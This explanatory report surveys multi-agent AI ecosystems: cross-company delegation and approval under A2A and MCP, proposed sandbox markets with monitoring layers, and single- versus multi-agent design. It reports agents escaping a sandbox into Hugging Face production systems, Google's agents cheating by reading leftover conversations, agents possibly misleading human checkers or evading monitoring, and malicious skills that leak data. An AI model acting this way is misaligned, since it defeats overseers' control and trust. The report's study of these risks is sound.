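The £5,200 order is over the buying agent's limit. The sales agent won't reserve the stock without an authorised order, so it moves its task to a state called "authorisation required" and explains what it needs. The buying agent can't approve the order, so it moves the task it is doing for the assistant into the same state. The assistant then asks the purchasing manager whether to approve the order.

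A2A defines this chain of paused tasks but leaves the companies to decide which purchases the manager's approval covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it. It also provides no way to check whether the manager is entitled to spend £5,200. AGNTCY points out that a working draft of the specification warns against assuming that one approval covers later messages on the same task. If the sales agent then offers faster delivery for £5,500, the manager has to approve again unless the companies have agreed otherwise.

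A2A recommends sending the approval directly to the agent that asked for it, over a secure channel. If the approval includes a password or digital key and passes back through the chain instead, every agent on the way may be able to read it.

The bicycle maker can set further limits on its own side. AGNTCY has released a system in which administrators allow or deny each tool, or require a person's approval before an agent uses it. For example, a company might require approval for a tool called "place_order". The software checks these rules on every call, so a change can apply from the next call.

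Such a rule works with MCP because each request names a tool. An A2A message has no field that names the operation it asks for, so the rule has nothing to match. The buying agent could write "we accept" to the sales agent without ever calling "place_order". The two companies could prevent this by agreeing that only orders placed through that tool are binding, but they would have to think of it themselves.

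AGNTCY proposes a more general solution, in which an agent would declare the operation it wants in a fixed format and the receiving agent would refuse to go beyond it. The declaration could only narrow the sender's existing authority, since otherwise an agent could gain new powers just by claiming them. Approval would then produce a short-lived digital permit for one action within one task.

In AGNTCY's example of the scheme, an engineer asks agents to find out why an online checkout has slowed down and approves the restart of one payment service. Five of the nine steps work with existing software. Developers still have to build the declaration, the permit, and the link between AGNTCY's approval rules and A2A's paused tasks. Limited delegation between companies is therefore only partly possible. A company can restrict which tools its agent uses, but there is no standard way to tell another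 company's agent exactly what a person has approved.

### Payment and the record

A2A doesn't handle payment. According to Ghumare, Google Cloud and PayPal are working on payment authorisation that runs alongside A2A. Metavert's *A2A Protocol (Agent-to-Agent Protocol)* names two separate commerce standards, AP2 and the Universal Commerce Protocol. The bicycle maker could also pay an invoice, as it does now.

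Both companies can keep records of the deal under the task's ID, and A2A recommends an audit trail for sensitive operations. But the protocol doesn't create a shared record. When the buyer requests the task's history, the sales agent may return only the most recent messages, so a careful buyer keeps its own copy. If the two companies' copies show different prices, A2A has no rule for deciding which is correct.

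Ghumare notes that companies monitor the A2A and MCP parts of a request separately, which makes a mistake harder to trace when it began in a tool. The developers of both protocols have added support for OpenTelemetry, a common format for following a request through several systems. This helps a company connect its own logs, but it doesn't give the bicycle maker access to the supplier's logs.

Developers can already test the technical side of such an exchange. A2A comes with an inspector that displays the raw messages and a kit that checks whether software written in different programming languages follows the specification. These tools can confirm that the sales agent sends its quote in the right format, but not that the bearings will arrive. A2A also has no reputation system to warn later buyers if a seller fails to deliver.

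### Sandbox economies

Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, would add such protections by building a controlled market around the agents. Their paper *Distributional AGI Safety* divides the safeguards into four layers.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules and incentives for interactions | Gated sandboxes, verified owners, bonds, automatic pauses |
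| Baseline agent safety | Set minimum standards for entry | Resistance to attack, reliable shutdown |
| Monitoring and oversight | Detect and respond to new failures | Live risk indicators, trained human overseers, simulated attacks |
| Regulation | Enforce accountability from outside | Legal liability, insurance, measures against monopoly |

Proposed federated ecosystems have four layers of safeguards because any one layer is likely to fail sometimes. If each layer missed one harmful action in ten and the misses were unrelated, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. If the same weakness caused the misses in every layer, as many as one in ten could get through. Such a shared weakness is a serious concern if the agents, the monitors and the AI systems that judge disputes all run on the same few models.

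In such a market, the bearing supplier's agent and any agents it created would each have a permanent cryptographic identity in a central directory, linked to the verified legal identity of the owner. The agent's reputation would depend on past deals, and the designers would have to stop sellers from faking satisfied customers. Before taking a high-stakes order, the agent would deposit a bond. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the buyer or to an insurance pool.

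The buyer could put the payment in a smart contract, a program that releases the money automatically when the supplier meets agreed conditions. Ordinary code can check a delivery date but can't judge whether complicated work is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues suggest an AI judge for that, though they acknowledge that it would need protection from manipulation.

The market would also be designed to make safe behaviour profitable. An agent that runs thorough safety checks costs more and responds more slowly, so careless competitors may undercut it. A trusted safety certificate might let the careful agent charge more. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to pay for the harm they do to others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee to add text to a shared database if the text were 95% identical to existing entries, because filling the database with near-duplicates makes everyone else's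 searches worse. They admit that repetition is sometimes useful, and setting the fee would require a good estimate of what new information is worth.

Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if it became dangerously fast or if one group of agents seized too many resources. They might respond to a small problem by raising charges for a few agents, and to a large one by pausing all but essential activity. Stopping an agent wouldn't stop the work it had already delegated to others, so the market would also have to track that work.

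### Openness and insulation

Containment conflicts with the purpose of the market. In a fully insulated sandbox, agents would have no direct access to the open internet, real financial systems or critical infrastructure. This is the safest arrangement, but it would prevent the bicycle maker from receiving its bearings. The market is valuable because it affects the outside world, and every channel that lets it do so is also a possible escape route. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "leakage problem".

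They prefer a permeable sandbox, in which the operator defines, monitors and controls every channel. The buying agent might search an approved catalogue but not the whole web, and a person might have to confirm its order before payment. Human checks can become impractical at scale. Someone who spends one minute on each order can check 480 in an eight-hour day, while a large population of agents might produce that many in seconds. A capable agent might also mislead the person checking.

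A permeable sandbox would have intentional openings as well as accidental ones, and existing sandboxes can fail through accidental ones even without a market inside them. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents trying to solve a benchmark escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Traceability conflicts with privacy in a similar way. Tomašev and colleagues propose a permanent ledger in which each entry is mathematically linked to the one before, so that nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. It would record the main factors behind each decision, including the buying agent's spending limit, which the bicycle maker wants to hide from suppliers. Agents that follow A2A's guidance would also let users request the deletion of their data, which is difficult with a permanent ledger.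 The market could keep the details in private storage and put only a digital fingerprint of them on the ledger, but someone would then have to control access to that storage.

Proposals differ on how open the safeguards should be. AGNTCY wants people to be able to inspect the mechanisms that determine whether one system trusts another. Tomašev and colleagues would hide details of the monitoring from the agents, which might otherwise learn to evade it. An operator could show the full system to independent auditors but not to participants, though a supplier whose agent had been expelled might reasonably want to know why.

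The sandbox proposal depends on a strong operator to run the directory, set the fees and pause trading, so in practice the market might resemble a closed platform. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the risk of someone capturing the infrastructure, and they list the balance between central and decentralised oversight as a question for regulators.

The four-layer framework is still a proposal. Tomašev and colleagues want researchers to prototype several market designs, starting with narrow uses that are easy to control. A market for standard bearings would be a more sensible first trial than one in which agents write and run software for each other.

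### The Internet of Agentics

Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, would rely less on a market operator and more on controls inside each organisation. Their design treats agents as services that companies can find, combine and govern, much as they already do with ordinary software. It has three layers:

- The **protocol layer** lets agents communicate. It includes MCP, A2A and AGNTCY's identity and messaging tools, as well as files of local instructions that tell an agent how to behave in a particular project.
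- The **systems layer** runs the agents. It includes the gateways that filter their requests, the registries that list them and the software that traces their actions.
- The **services layer** deals with how companies combine, price and trust agents.

In the purchase, the protocol layer would carry the negotiation, and the bicycle maker's gateway would stop the buying agent from using forbidden tools. The services layer would cover the terms on which the supplier offers its agent, including price and reliability.

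Xiong and colleagues warn against assuming that systems can trust each other because they can connect. An MCP server can describe a tool accurately without guaranteeing that a particular use of it is safe or permitted. They also say that A2A lets companies cooperate without revealing how their agents work, which companies like, but that this makes it harder to find errors and decide who is liable. They expect companies to need more detailed logs and audit trails than A2A guarantees.

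Controls inside each company need no agreement on a central operator, so each company can introduce them on its own. But neither the bicycle maker's gateway nor the supplier's can detect a problem that appears only across many companies, such as several suppliers' pricing agents learning to keep prices high without communicating. Tomašev and colleagues would look for this in records of the whole market, which somebody would have to hold.

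Many of the parts that Xiong and colleagues describe exist, but their paper only outlines how the parts might fit together. They didn't build the whole system or measure its performance. They relied partly on industry documents, which they treat as evidence of what designers intend.

### Self-organisation and accountability

Holos, another design from 2026, relies on self-organisation, so nobody has to plan every working relationship in advance. If the supplier runs short of bearings, its sales agent might find another factory, a haulier and a customs agent by itself, and each of those might bring in others.

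This flexibility makes it harder to establish who is responsible. Suppose the bearings arrive late because the customs agent entered the wrong code. The bicycle maker gave a task only to the sales agent, and A2A's opacity means it may not know the customs agent exists. Each participant may be able to show that it did roughly what it was asked, which would leave the bicycle maker with nobody to hold responsible. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands".

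One solution is to make the sales agent's owner responsible for everything that agent delegates, as a building contractor often is for subcontractors. The buyer then needs to know only one company, although that company may become reluctant to use unfamiliar agents. Another is to make each agent pass on less authority than it received and to record every handoff, as AGNTCY's proposed permit would do with a list of the agents in the chain. Agents could still choose their own partners, but only among those with a verified identity, which would remove some of the freedom that makes self-organisation attractive.

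## The case for one well-equipped agent

Much of the infrastructure of a federated ecosystem, including agent cards, task states and permits, exists because separate agents have separate contexts and must pass information between them. Many developers think it is usually better to give all the work to one agent. Their argument is mostly about agents owned by a single company, where the number of agents is an engineering choice. It also matters for federated ecosystems, because an agent that can do a whole job has less need to hire others.

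### Cognition's two principles

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) advised developers against splitting a task among agents that work in parallel. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and the post describes what the company had learned by June 2025.

Yan's example is a request to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. An orchestrator asks one subagent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first subagent misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the original game. The orchestrator has to combine two pieces that don't match.

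Sending both subagents the original request may not solve this, because a request often comes out of a long conversation, and the orchestrator may have read files and settled questions before dividing the work. Yan's first principle is therefore to share context, including the full record of what other agents have done.

Even with that record, the bird and the background could clash in visual style, because the subagents work at the same time and neither has the other's drawing in its context. The second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions. An agent that draws a pixelated pipe has chosen a style for the game, although nobody asked it to. A single agent working through the task in order avoids the clash, because the finished background is in its context when it starts on the bird.

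Yan also gave coding tools as an example. In 2024, many of them had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model sometimes misread a slight ambiguity and made the wrong change. By 2025, it was more common for one model to decide on the edit and make it.

Yan argued against dividing work among agents as people do, because agents in 2025 couldn't reliably talk through conflicts in their code the way engineers can. According to jxnl.co's (2025) account of Cognition's reasoning, agents lacked the ability to keep track of what a colleague knows and still needs to be told. Yan expected them to acquire this ability as they got better at communicating with people. In *Multi-Agents* (2026), he narrowed his advice, accepting teams in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes the changes.

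The Flappy Bird example also somewhat understates what an orchestrator can do. An orchestrator could have prevented most of the trouble by fixing the art style, screen size and physics in advance, though it would first have had to identify which decisions mattered. The danger is much smaller when subagents only look things up. Yan noted that Claude Code's subagents at the time usually only answered questions, and that the main agent never worked in parallel with them.

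### Anthropic's advice to start with one agent

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026) recommends starting with one agent and adding others only when there is evidence that they help. Anthropic had seen teams spend months on elaborate systems and then get equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt.

In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens, the small units of text that providers charge for, as single agents doing equivalent tasks. The extra tokens went on copying context to each agent, sending messages between agents and summarising results for handoffs. Anthropic doesn't say which tasks it tested, so the range is only a rough guide. But Anthropic sells tokens, so advice to use fewer of them doesn't obviously serve its commercial interest.

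One experiment divided software development among planner, implementer, tester and reviewer agents, which used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic compares the loss of detail at each handoff to a "telephone game", and advises dividing work according to the context each part needs. The agent that writes a feature should also test it, because its context already contains the reasons for its choices. Different agents can research Asian and European markets, because neither task depends much on the other.

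Anthropic describes three situations in which several agents consistently do better:

- **Polluted context.** A support agent diagnosing a fault may need to look up an order, which adds more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history to its context. A subagent can read the history and return the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.
- **Parallel work.** Several subagents can search more material than one agent can fit in its context. The main benefit is thoroughness. The whole job often takes longer than it would with one agent, because there is so much more computation.
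- **Specialisation.** An agent with more than about 20 tools may struggle to choose between them. Some roles also need conflicting instructions, such as patience with customers and severity towards code.

Polluted context and excess tools both limit what one agent can handle at once. Developers have been working on ways to relax these limits without adding agents.

### Compaction

Codex and Claude Code both shorten their conversation history as they approach their context limits, a process developers call compaction. In Anthropic's version, the model summarises the older part of the conversation, and the software replaces that part with the summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, compaction also protects the quality of responses, which declines as a conversation grows. Developers can keep the most recent turns word for word. OpenAI offers a similar feature.

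The results depend heavily on the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84% with the same setup. The newer models may also have been better at searching, so compaction may not explain the whole gap.

An agent can also keep notes in files. Anthropic compared two models playing Pokémon, each after 14,000 steps. Sonnet 3.5 had only reached the second town and had written 31 files, including two with almost the same facts about caterpillars. Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had 10 organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures.

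The objection is that summaries lose information. Anthropic tells developers to write their own summarising instructions if the default summary drops something a later step needs, but on a long job it can be hard to predict what later steps will need. Yan also found good summaries hard to produce. Cognition trained a small model to write them, and Yan accepted that an agent using such summaries would still eventually reach a limit.

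After compaction, an agent lacks the full record of its earlier work, much as a subagent lacks the full record of the orchestrator's. A single agent can therefore also break Yan's rule about sharing context, but only when its context fills up, whereas a team risks breaking it every time an agent delegates.

### Tool search and code

Tools take up context before an agent starts work, because the model needs a description of each one. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example in which descriptions of 58 tools from five workplace services use about 55,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* adds that a model's ability to pick the right tool declines significantly when it has more than 30 to 50 tools.

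With tool search, the agent starts with a search tool and perhaps a few others it uses constantly. When it needs to use GitHub, it searches for "github", and the software adds the full descriptions of the matching tools to its context. In Anthropic's example, this cuts the context used before work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

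This weakens the case for splitting customer records, marketing and messaging among three specialist agents just because the three areas have more than 40 tools between them. One agent can find the few it needs. It may still miss a tool with a vague name or description, but an orchestrator can also send a request to the wrong specialist.

Agents can keep bulky results out of their context by writing code. Suppose a manager asks which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. Calling the tools one at a time would put more than 2,000 expense items into the agent's context. Instead, the agent can write a short program that fetches the expenses, adds them up and returns only the two or three names. The program does what the order-lookup subagent did, without a second agent.

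On BrowseComp, letting Opus 4.6 filter its tool results in this way raised its accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%. Letting it start subagents improved on the best single-agent result by only 2.8%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the subagents were added to an agent that already had the other aids, but it suggests trying those aids before subagents.

### Skills in place of specialists

A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load when it needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes one for working with PDFs. At first the agent has only the skill's name and a short description. If a task involves a PDF, it reads the main instructions, and if it has to fill in a form, it opens a second file about forms. It can also run a script to extract the form's fields, without loading the script or the whole PDF into its context.

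Zhang and Murag (2025) of Anthropic summarise the idea in the title of a talk, *Don't Build Agents, Build Skills Instead*. An insurer could, for example, turn its coverage and weather agents into two skills for one claims agent.

In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) took teams of three or four agents and rewrote each agent's role as a skill for a single agent, which applied the skills in one response. The tasks were school mathematics, coding and questions that require combining several facts. The single agent used 54% fewer tokens on average than the teams and took about half as long. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% in mathematics, rose from 84% to 88% on the factual questions and stayed at 100% in coding. The coding test checked only whether the code was syntactically valid, so that score means little. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini,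 a small and now old model.

Li also tested how the size of the skill library affects accuracy. Two older models chose the right skill more than 90% of the time from libraries of up to 20, but only about 20% of the time from 200. Much of the drop was due to skills with similar descriptions. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly different skills, but when the 20 consisted of ten pairs with similar descriptions, accuracy fell by 18 to 30%. Having the agent choose a category of skills first reduced the problem. Anthropic's results with tool search suggest that newer systems can manage much larger collections.

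Skills could also lead to an ecosystem where firms trade skills rather than agents. Anthropic has published its skill format as an open standard, so thousands of firms could supply expertise to one general agent without running agents of their own. This market would still need ways to establish trust, because a malicious skill can contain instructions for an agent to leak data. Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources.

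### Better models need less structure

Developers often add agents to make up for a model's weaknesses, and these additions can remain in place after newer models no longer have those weaknesses. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work prematurely as it approached its context limit, a behaviour Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Anthropic's engineers responded by stopping the agent, clearing its context and starting a fresh one with a written handoff. Opus 4.5 largely lacked this behaviour, so the engineers removed the resets.

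*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in benchmark results. The researchers reran teams that had done well with an early ChatGPT model, this time using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the single agent's failures that the team eliminated.

| Test | Model | One agent | Team | Failures eliminated |
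|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (HumanEval) | ChatGPT | 67.0% | 87.7% | 63% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.2% | 93.2% | 31% |
| Coding (MBPP) | ChatGPT | 52.2% | 68.2% | 33% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.6% | 80.8% | 6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | ChatGPT | 77.0% | 85.0% | 35% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.8% | 94.6% | 13% |

A team can't gain much when a single agent already scores over 90%, so some of the decline in the teams' advantage was inevitable. But the teams also fixed a smaller share of the single agent's failures, which the ceiling on scores doesn't explain.

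The exception was AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where teams consistently did better than single agents but used about 220 times as many input tokens. This suggests that better models remove the need for a team on any particular task, while people keep finding harder tasks.

An experiment that Anthropic published in March 2026 supports this. An engineer asked for a program for making retro video games. Opus 4.5, working alone, produced one in which the characters didn't respond to the controls. A team of three agents (a planner, a builder and an evaluator) produced a game that worked, at more than 20 times the cost.

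When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer stopped dividing the work into short stages, and the builder worked coherently for over two hours on a music program. The evaluator became an unnecessary expense on tasks that the new model could do reliably, but it still helped with harder parts. For example, it found that the music program's record button didn't record anything. Without the planner, the builder produced fewer features. The engineer concluded that as models improve, the useful arrangements change but their range doesn't shrink.

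### One memory and one log

A person with one agent only has to explain things once. If the same agent manages someone's diary, budget and restaurant bookings, it can avoid booking an expensive dinner the night before an early flight. Three separate agents would have to exchange that information, and one might not realise that another needed it. According to jxnl.co, Cognition thinks users should feel they are dealing with "one continuous decision maker".

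Keeping one history can also be cheaper. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* attributes part of a single agent's advantage to caching, in which the model's server saves its processing of earlier text. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text. If the history is 20,000 tokens long and the next step adds 1,000, the input for a continuing agent costs as much as 3,000 uncached tokens. A new agent with different opening instructions can't reuse the cache, so all 21,000 tokens are charged at the normal price. The saving disappears if the new agent needs only a short brief.

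The obvious objection to a single agent is that it is a single point of failure, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) likewise lists fault tolerance as a benefit of teams, but warns that they create conflicting versions of the work and delays while agents wait for the slowest member.

If an agent crashes, the owner doesn't need a team, because another copy of the agent can continue from the saved history. Bad judgement is harder to deal with because the copy is likely to share it. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and that it was much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of itself. The evaluator still needed several rounds of adjustment, because at first it found real faults and then approved the work anyway. Checking is probably the best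 reason to add a second agent, and it requires little shared context, since a tester can run a program without knowing why the builder wrote it that way.

A single agent is also easier to debug. Gao and colleagues describe a team of mathematical agents in which one solver found the correct answer, 55. A summarising agent reported only that the solvers disagreed, and in the next round the same solver changed its answer to 28. To find the mistake, a developer has to compare what each agent received with what the others had produced. A single agent's history would have kept the original solution, at least until it was compacted into a summary, and the developer can save a full log even then.

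### Central reasoning with distributed execution

A single agent can handle work spread across many machines. *Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a system in which a central "parent" service manages the model, the conversation and the list of tools, while "child" machines carry out commands. An engineer might ask the agent to fix a program on a server that blocks incoming connections. The server opens a connection to the parent, the parent sends it commands, and the results return to the central conversation. The engineer can then switch to another machine without starting a new conversation.

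Zhang and Jiang argue that histories are easier to inspect and connect if they are in one place, and that a child is simpler to set up if it doesn't have to call a model. In their tests, each command took about two network round trips, and passing it through the parent added less than a millisecond for a small file read and about 12 milliseconds for a larger write.

These measurements show that remote execution can be fast, but not that central reasoning is better. Zhang and Jiang say they didn't compare their system with a decentralised alternative, and their tests used scripted commands, with no model making decisions. The drawbacks they list are that every site depends on the parent being available, and that private information and authority over all the machines are concentrated in one place. They suggest that federation or local autonomy may be preferable where availability and network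 access matter most, as they might for equipment that often loses its connection.

Their tests also show that a central log can be wrong. In one set of eight trials, a script that logged in to one machine through another wrote a file to the wrong machine every time, while every check within the session reported success. Only a separate inspection of the machines revealed the mistake.

### Data that other owners won't share

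The Linglong design works only if every machine accepts the parent's authority. A company can arrange that for its own servers, but not for its suppliers'. Li's method of turning agents into skills has the same limit. It fails when the agents have opposing aims or private information, such as the reserve prices that the buyer and supplier each keep secret. Gao and colleagues also list privacy as one of the remaining advantages of multi-agent systems.

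The defender of a single agent can reply that the other owner may not need an agent, as with the laboratory that sells its data through an ordinary interface. A hospital that won't release patient records could offer a researcher's agent a tool that accepts approved statistical questions and returns only totals. This works when the hospital can write down in advance which questions it will answer. If it wants to judge each request on its merits or bargain over the terms, it needs someone or something other than the researcher's agent to make those decisions for it.

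## The case for many agents under one manager

A company that finds one agent too limited can run several of its own and put one in charge, rather than work with agents that belong to someone else. Anthropic, Cognition and Google have all built systems like this. They are attractive because several agents provide extra contexts and independent checks, and a single owner avoids the trouble of dealing with outsiders.

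### Anthropic's research system

An early example is the Research feature that Anthropic added to Claude in 2025. As *How we built our multi-agent research system* explains, a lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, because the software cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then starts three to five subagents at once, which research different parts of the question and report back. If their findings leave gaps, it can start more.

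On an internal evaluation, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the task into smaller ones and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The 90.2% appears to be a relative gain. If so, and if scores can't exceed 100%, the single agent scored less than 53%. Anthropic published neither the scores nor the questions. It says such teams do especially well on broad searches like the one for board members.

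Teams also use more tokens than single agents. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, the web-search test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

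This leaves open whether one agent with four times the tokens would have done as well. In 2025 it would probably have run out of context. Compaction and code that filters search results now let one agent process far more material. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 these aids, adding subagents raised its BrowseComp score by only 2.8 percentage points. The two tests differ, but much of the team's advantage in 2025 probably came from limits that single agents have since partly overcome.

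Managing the subagents was difficult too. Early versions of the system started as many as 50 for a simple question. When the lead agent told several subagents only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one studied the 2021 shortage of car chips and two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic's engineers told the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format and clear boundaries, and to use one agent for simple facts and more than ten only for complex research.

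Anthropic thought most coding was a poor fit for this design because coding has fewer tasks that agents can do in parallel. Cognition has since found other uses for a second agent in coding.

### One writer and a reviewer

In April 2026, ten months after advising developers against multi-agent systems, Yan described several that Cognition now uses. In most of them, one agent does all the writing while others review or advise. This avoids the conflicts he still expects when agents edit the same work in parallel.

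Cognition's coding agent, Devin, has a separate reviewer that checks its changes before a person looks at them. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per change, and about 58% of them are severe bugs, such as logic errors and security holes. Yan doesn't say how often the reviewer raises a false alarm.

Yan reports that this works best when the two agents share no context beforehand, which is surprising, since his first principle was to share as much context as possible. The reviewer starts with only the changed code and looks up anything else it needs. Yan gives two main reasons why the reviewer can find more this way.

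The first is that the reviewer doesn't start with the coding agent's assumptions. Suppose a user tells Devin to write customers' passwords to a log while investigating a login fault. Devin has that instruction in its context, so it may treat the logging as acceptable. The reviewer has only the code, so it is more likely to report the logging as a security hole.

The second reason is that models make worse decisions as their context grows, a problem known as "context rot". After several hours, a coding agent's context is full of error messages, abandoned ideas and files it no longer needs. The reviewer has much less text in its context, so it is more likely to notice a subtle mistake.

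Neither reason requires a different model. A clean context removes the mistakes that come from the conversation, which may be a large share of the mistakes in a long coding job, but it doesn't fix the gaps in training that make Singer and Garzino Demo doubt a model's criticism of its own work.

A reviewer with no context will also object to things the user wanted. Devin therefore uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which comments to act on. Without this step, the two agents could repeat the same disagreement indefinitely or override the user.

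Developers in other fields also limit what a reviewer can read. In *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for theoretical physics, reviewers receive only the material they are checking and their own tools, so that they can rederive results independently. In *GANDR* (2026), a system for answering legal questions, the critic receives the question, the relevant legal passages and the final draft, but never the drafter's reasoning. The critic can't block a first draft that passes a fixed check of its structure, but the system records the critic's objections.

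The software around reviewers can fail even when the reviewers are good. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a team of agents that searched for mathematical proofs and had three reviewers running on different companies' models. When one agent wrongly announced a solution, two reviewers rejected it for mathematical reasons. The third returned a technical error, which the system also recorded as a rejection, so the result looked unanimous. This did no harm because the proof was wrong, but the same fault could count against a correct proof.

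### Advisers and managers

Cognition also tried a design in which a cheap, fast model does the work and consults a more capable one, the "smart friend", when it gets stuck. The weaker model has to judge when it needs help and what to ask, and Cognition's SWE-1.5 model did this too poorly for the design to work well.

The design worked better when both models were strong. Cognition has paired Claude with GPT so that each task, such as debugging or writing tests, can go to the model that is better at it. A company can therefore get some of the benefits of diversity by renting models from rival vendors, without its agents dealing with another company's agents.

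For jobs that might take a week, a manager Devin splits the work among child Devins and coordinates them. The children all write code, which stretches the single-writer rule and means the manager has to keep their tasks from overlapping. Yan says it took a lot of work to make the system coherent. Managers gave over-detailed instructions about code they had little context on, agents assumed their children had information that the children had never received, and children didn't pass on discoveries that other agents needed.

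Yan calls unstructured swarms, in which arbitrary networks of agents negotiate with each other, "mostly a distraction". He gives no measurements, but Cognition has experience running agents for customers. His judgement is also about how one company should organise its own agents. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent negotiate because neither company would let the other's manager, however capable, make its decisions.

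### Five coordination patterns

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five ways to organise a team.

| Pattern | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator-verifier | One agent produces work and another accepts it or sends it back | Checking replies to customers | A verifier with vague criteria approves everything |
| Orchestrator-subagent | A lead agent delegates short tasks and combines the results | Separate security and style checks on new code | Details get lost on their way through the lead agent |
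| Agent team | A coordinator gives tasks to workers that keep their context from one task to the next | Moving many services to a new framework | Workers may make incompatible changes |
| Message bus | A router sends each event to the agents that handle that type | Investigating security alerts | If the router drops an event, nobody may notice |
| Shared state | Agents read and write a common store, with no coordinator | Research across papers, patents and news | Agents may repeat work or reply to each other endlessly |

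Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents, which it says suits the widest range of problems with the least coordination. But one subagent's discovery reaches another only if the orchestrator identifies it as relevant. For instance, if a security subagent finds a flaw in the login system, the subagent assessing the software's overall design may never receive that information.

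A shared store solves this problem, because every agent can read a finding as soon as another agent writes it down. The system also keeps running if one agent stops. But it needs a rule for when to finish, such as a time limit or several rounds with no new findings.

Some systems combine a manager with a shared memory. In *Danus* (2026), a main agent plans mathematical research, several workers write proofs, and the team shares a graph of facts as its memory. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a team of agents that share a memory and translate a physics theory into a form a computer can check. A cheap agent looks for a workable approach before an expensive one attempts the proof, and a reviewer and a fixer have at most five rounds to agree.

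### Google's agent teams

*Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)* (Google, 2026) describes one of the largest recent examples. It reports that a team of agents built a basic operating system from a single prompt, and that the system could run a version of the game Doom. The job took 93 subagents and 15,314 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which would cost $916.92 at Google's prices.

The orchestrator divided the work among agents that planned, programmed, reviewed and tested. It never wrote code itself. An auditor looked for cheating, such as a program with the expected test answers written into it. The team's first success came suspiciously quickly, and Google found that the agents had cheated by consulting conversations left over from earlier runs.

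Google acknowledges that simple operating systems are a common student project with many public examples. It also says that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, couldn't do the job, so the better model probably mattered as well as the teamwork.

By August, Google (2026) was reporting that the same framework, Teamwork, had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science with a newer model. Cornelißen (2026), in *Antigravity*, explains that agents try different solutions in parallel and automatic checks show which ones work. The check might be a simulator, a proof checker or software tests. When agents rewrite a large program, the new version has to pass the original tests, so they can't succeed by changing the tests.

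A different Google team, Cogentic, produced Google DeepMind's number theory results of December 2026. Every whole number factors into primes in only one way, but this rule can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields. The class group measures this failure. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Cogentic proved that one part of the class group, the 5-torsion subgroup, has an average size of exactly 2 across imaginary quadratic fields. Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted this average in 1984.

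A Chinese news report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), describes how the team works:

1. A scheduler divides the problem into several lines of attack, and separate agents pursue them in parallel.
2. Some reviewers look for errors in each draft, and others compare all the drafts from a round to find blind spots they share. Reviewers treat every step as wrong and every citation as fake until they have proof.
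3. If the reviewers reject a draft, the team still saves any intermediate results that pass a second check. It records these in a permanent ledger, along with the dead ends.

The scheduler isn't allowed to guess the answer or favour an approach. This rule addresses the worry that a cautious manager will reject strange ideas too early, but it only reduces the scheduler's influence, because the scheduler still chooses which lines of inquiry to pursue.

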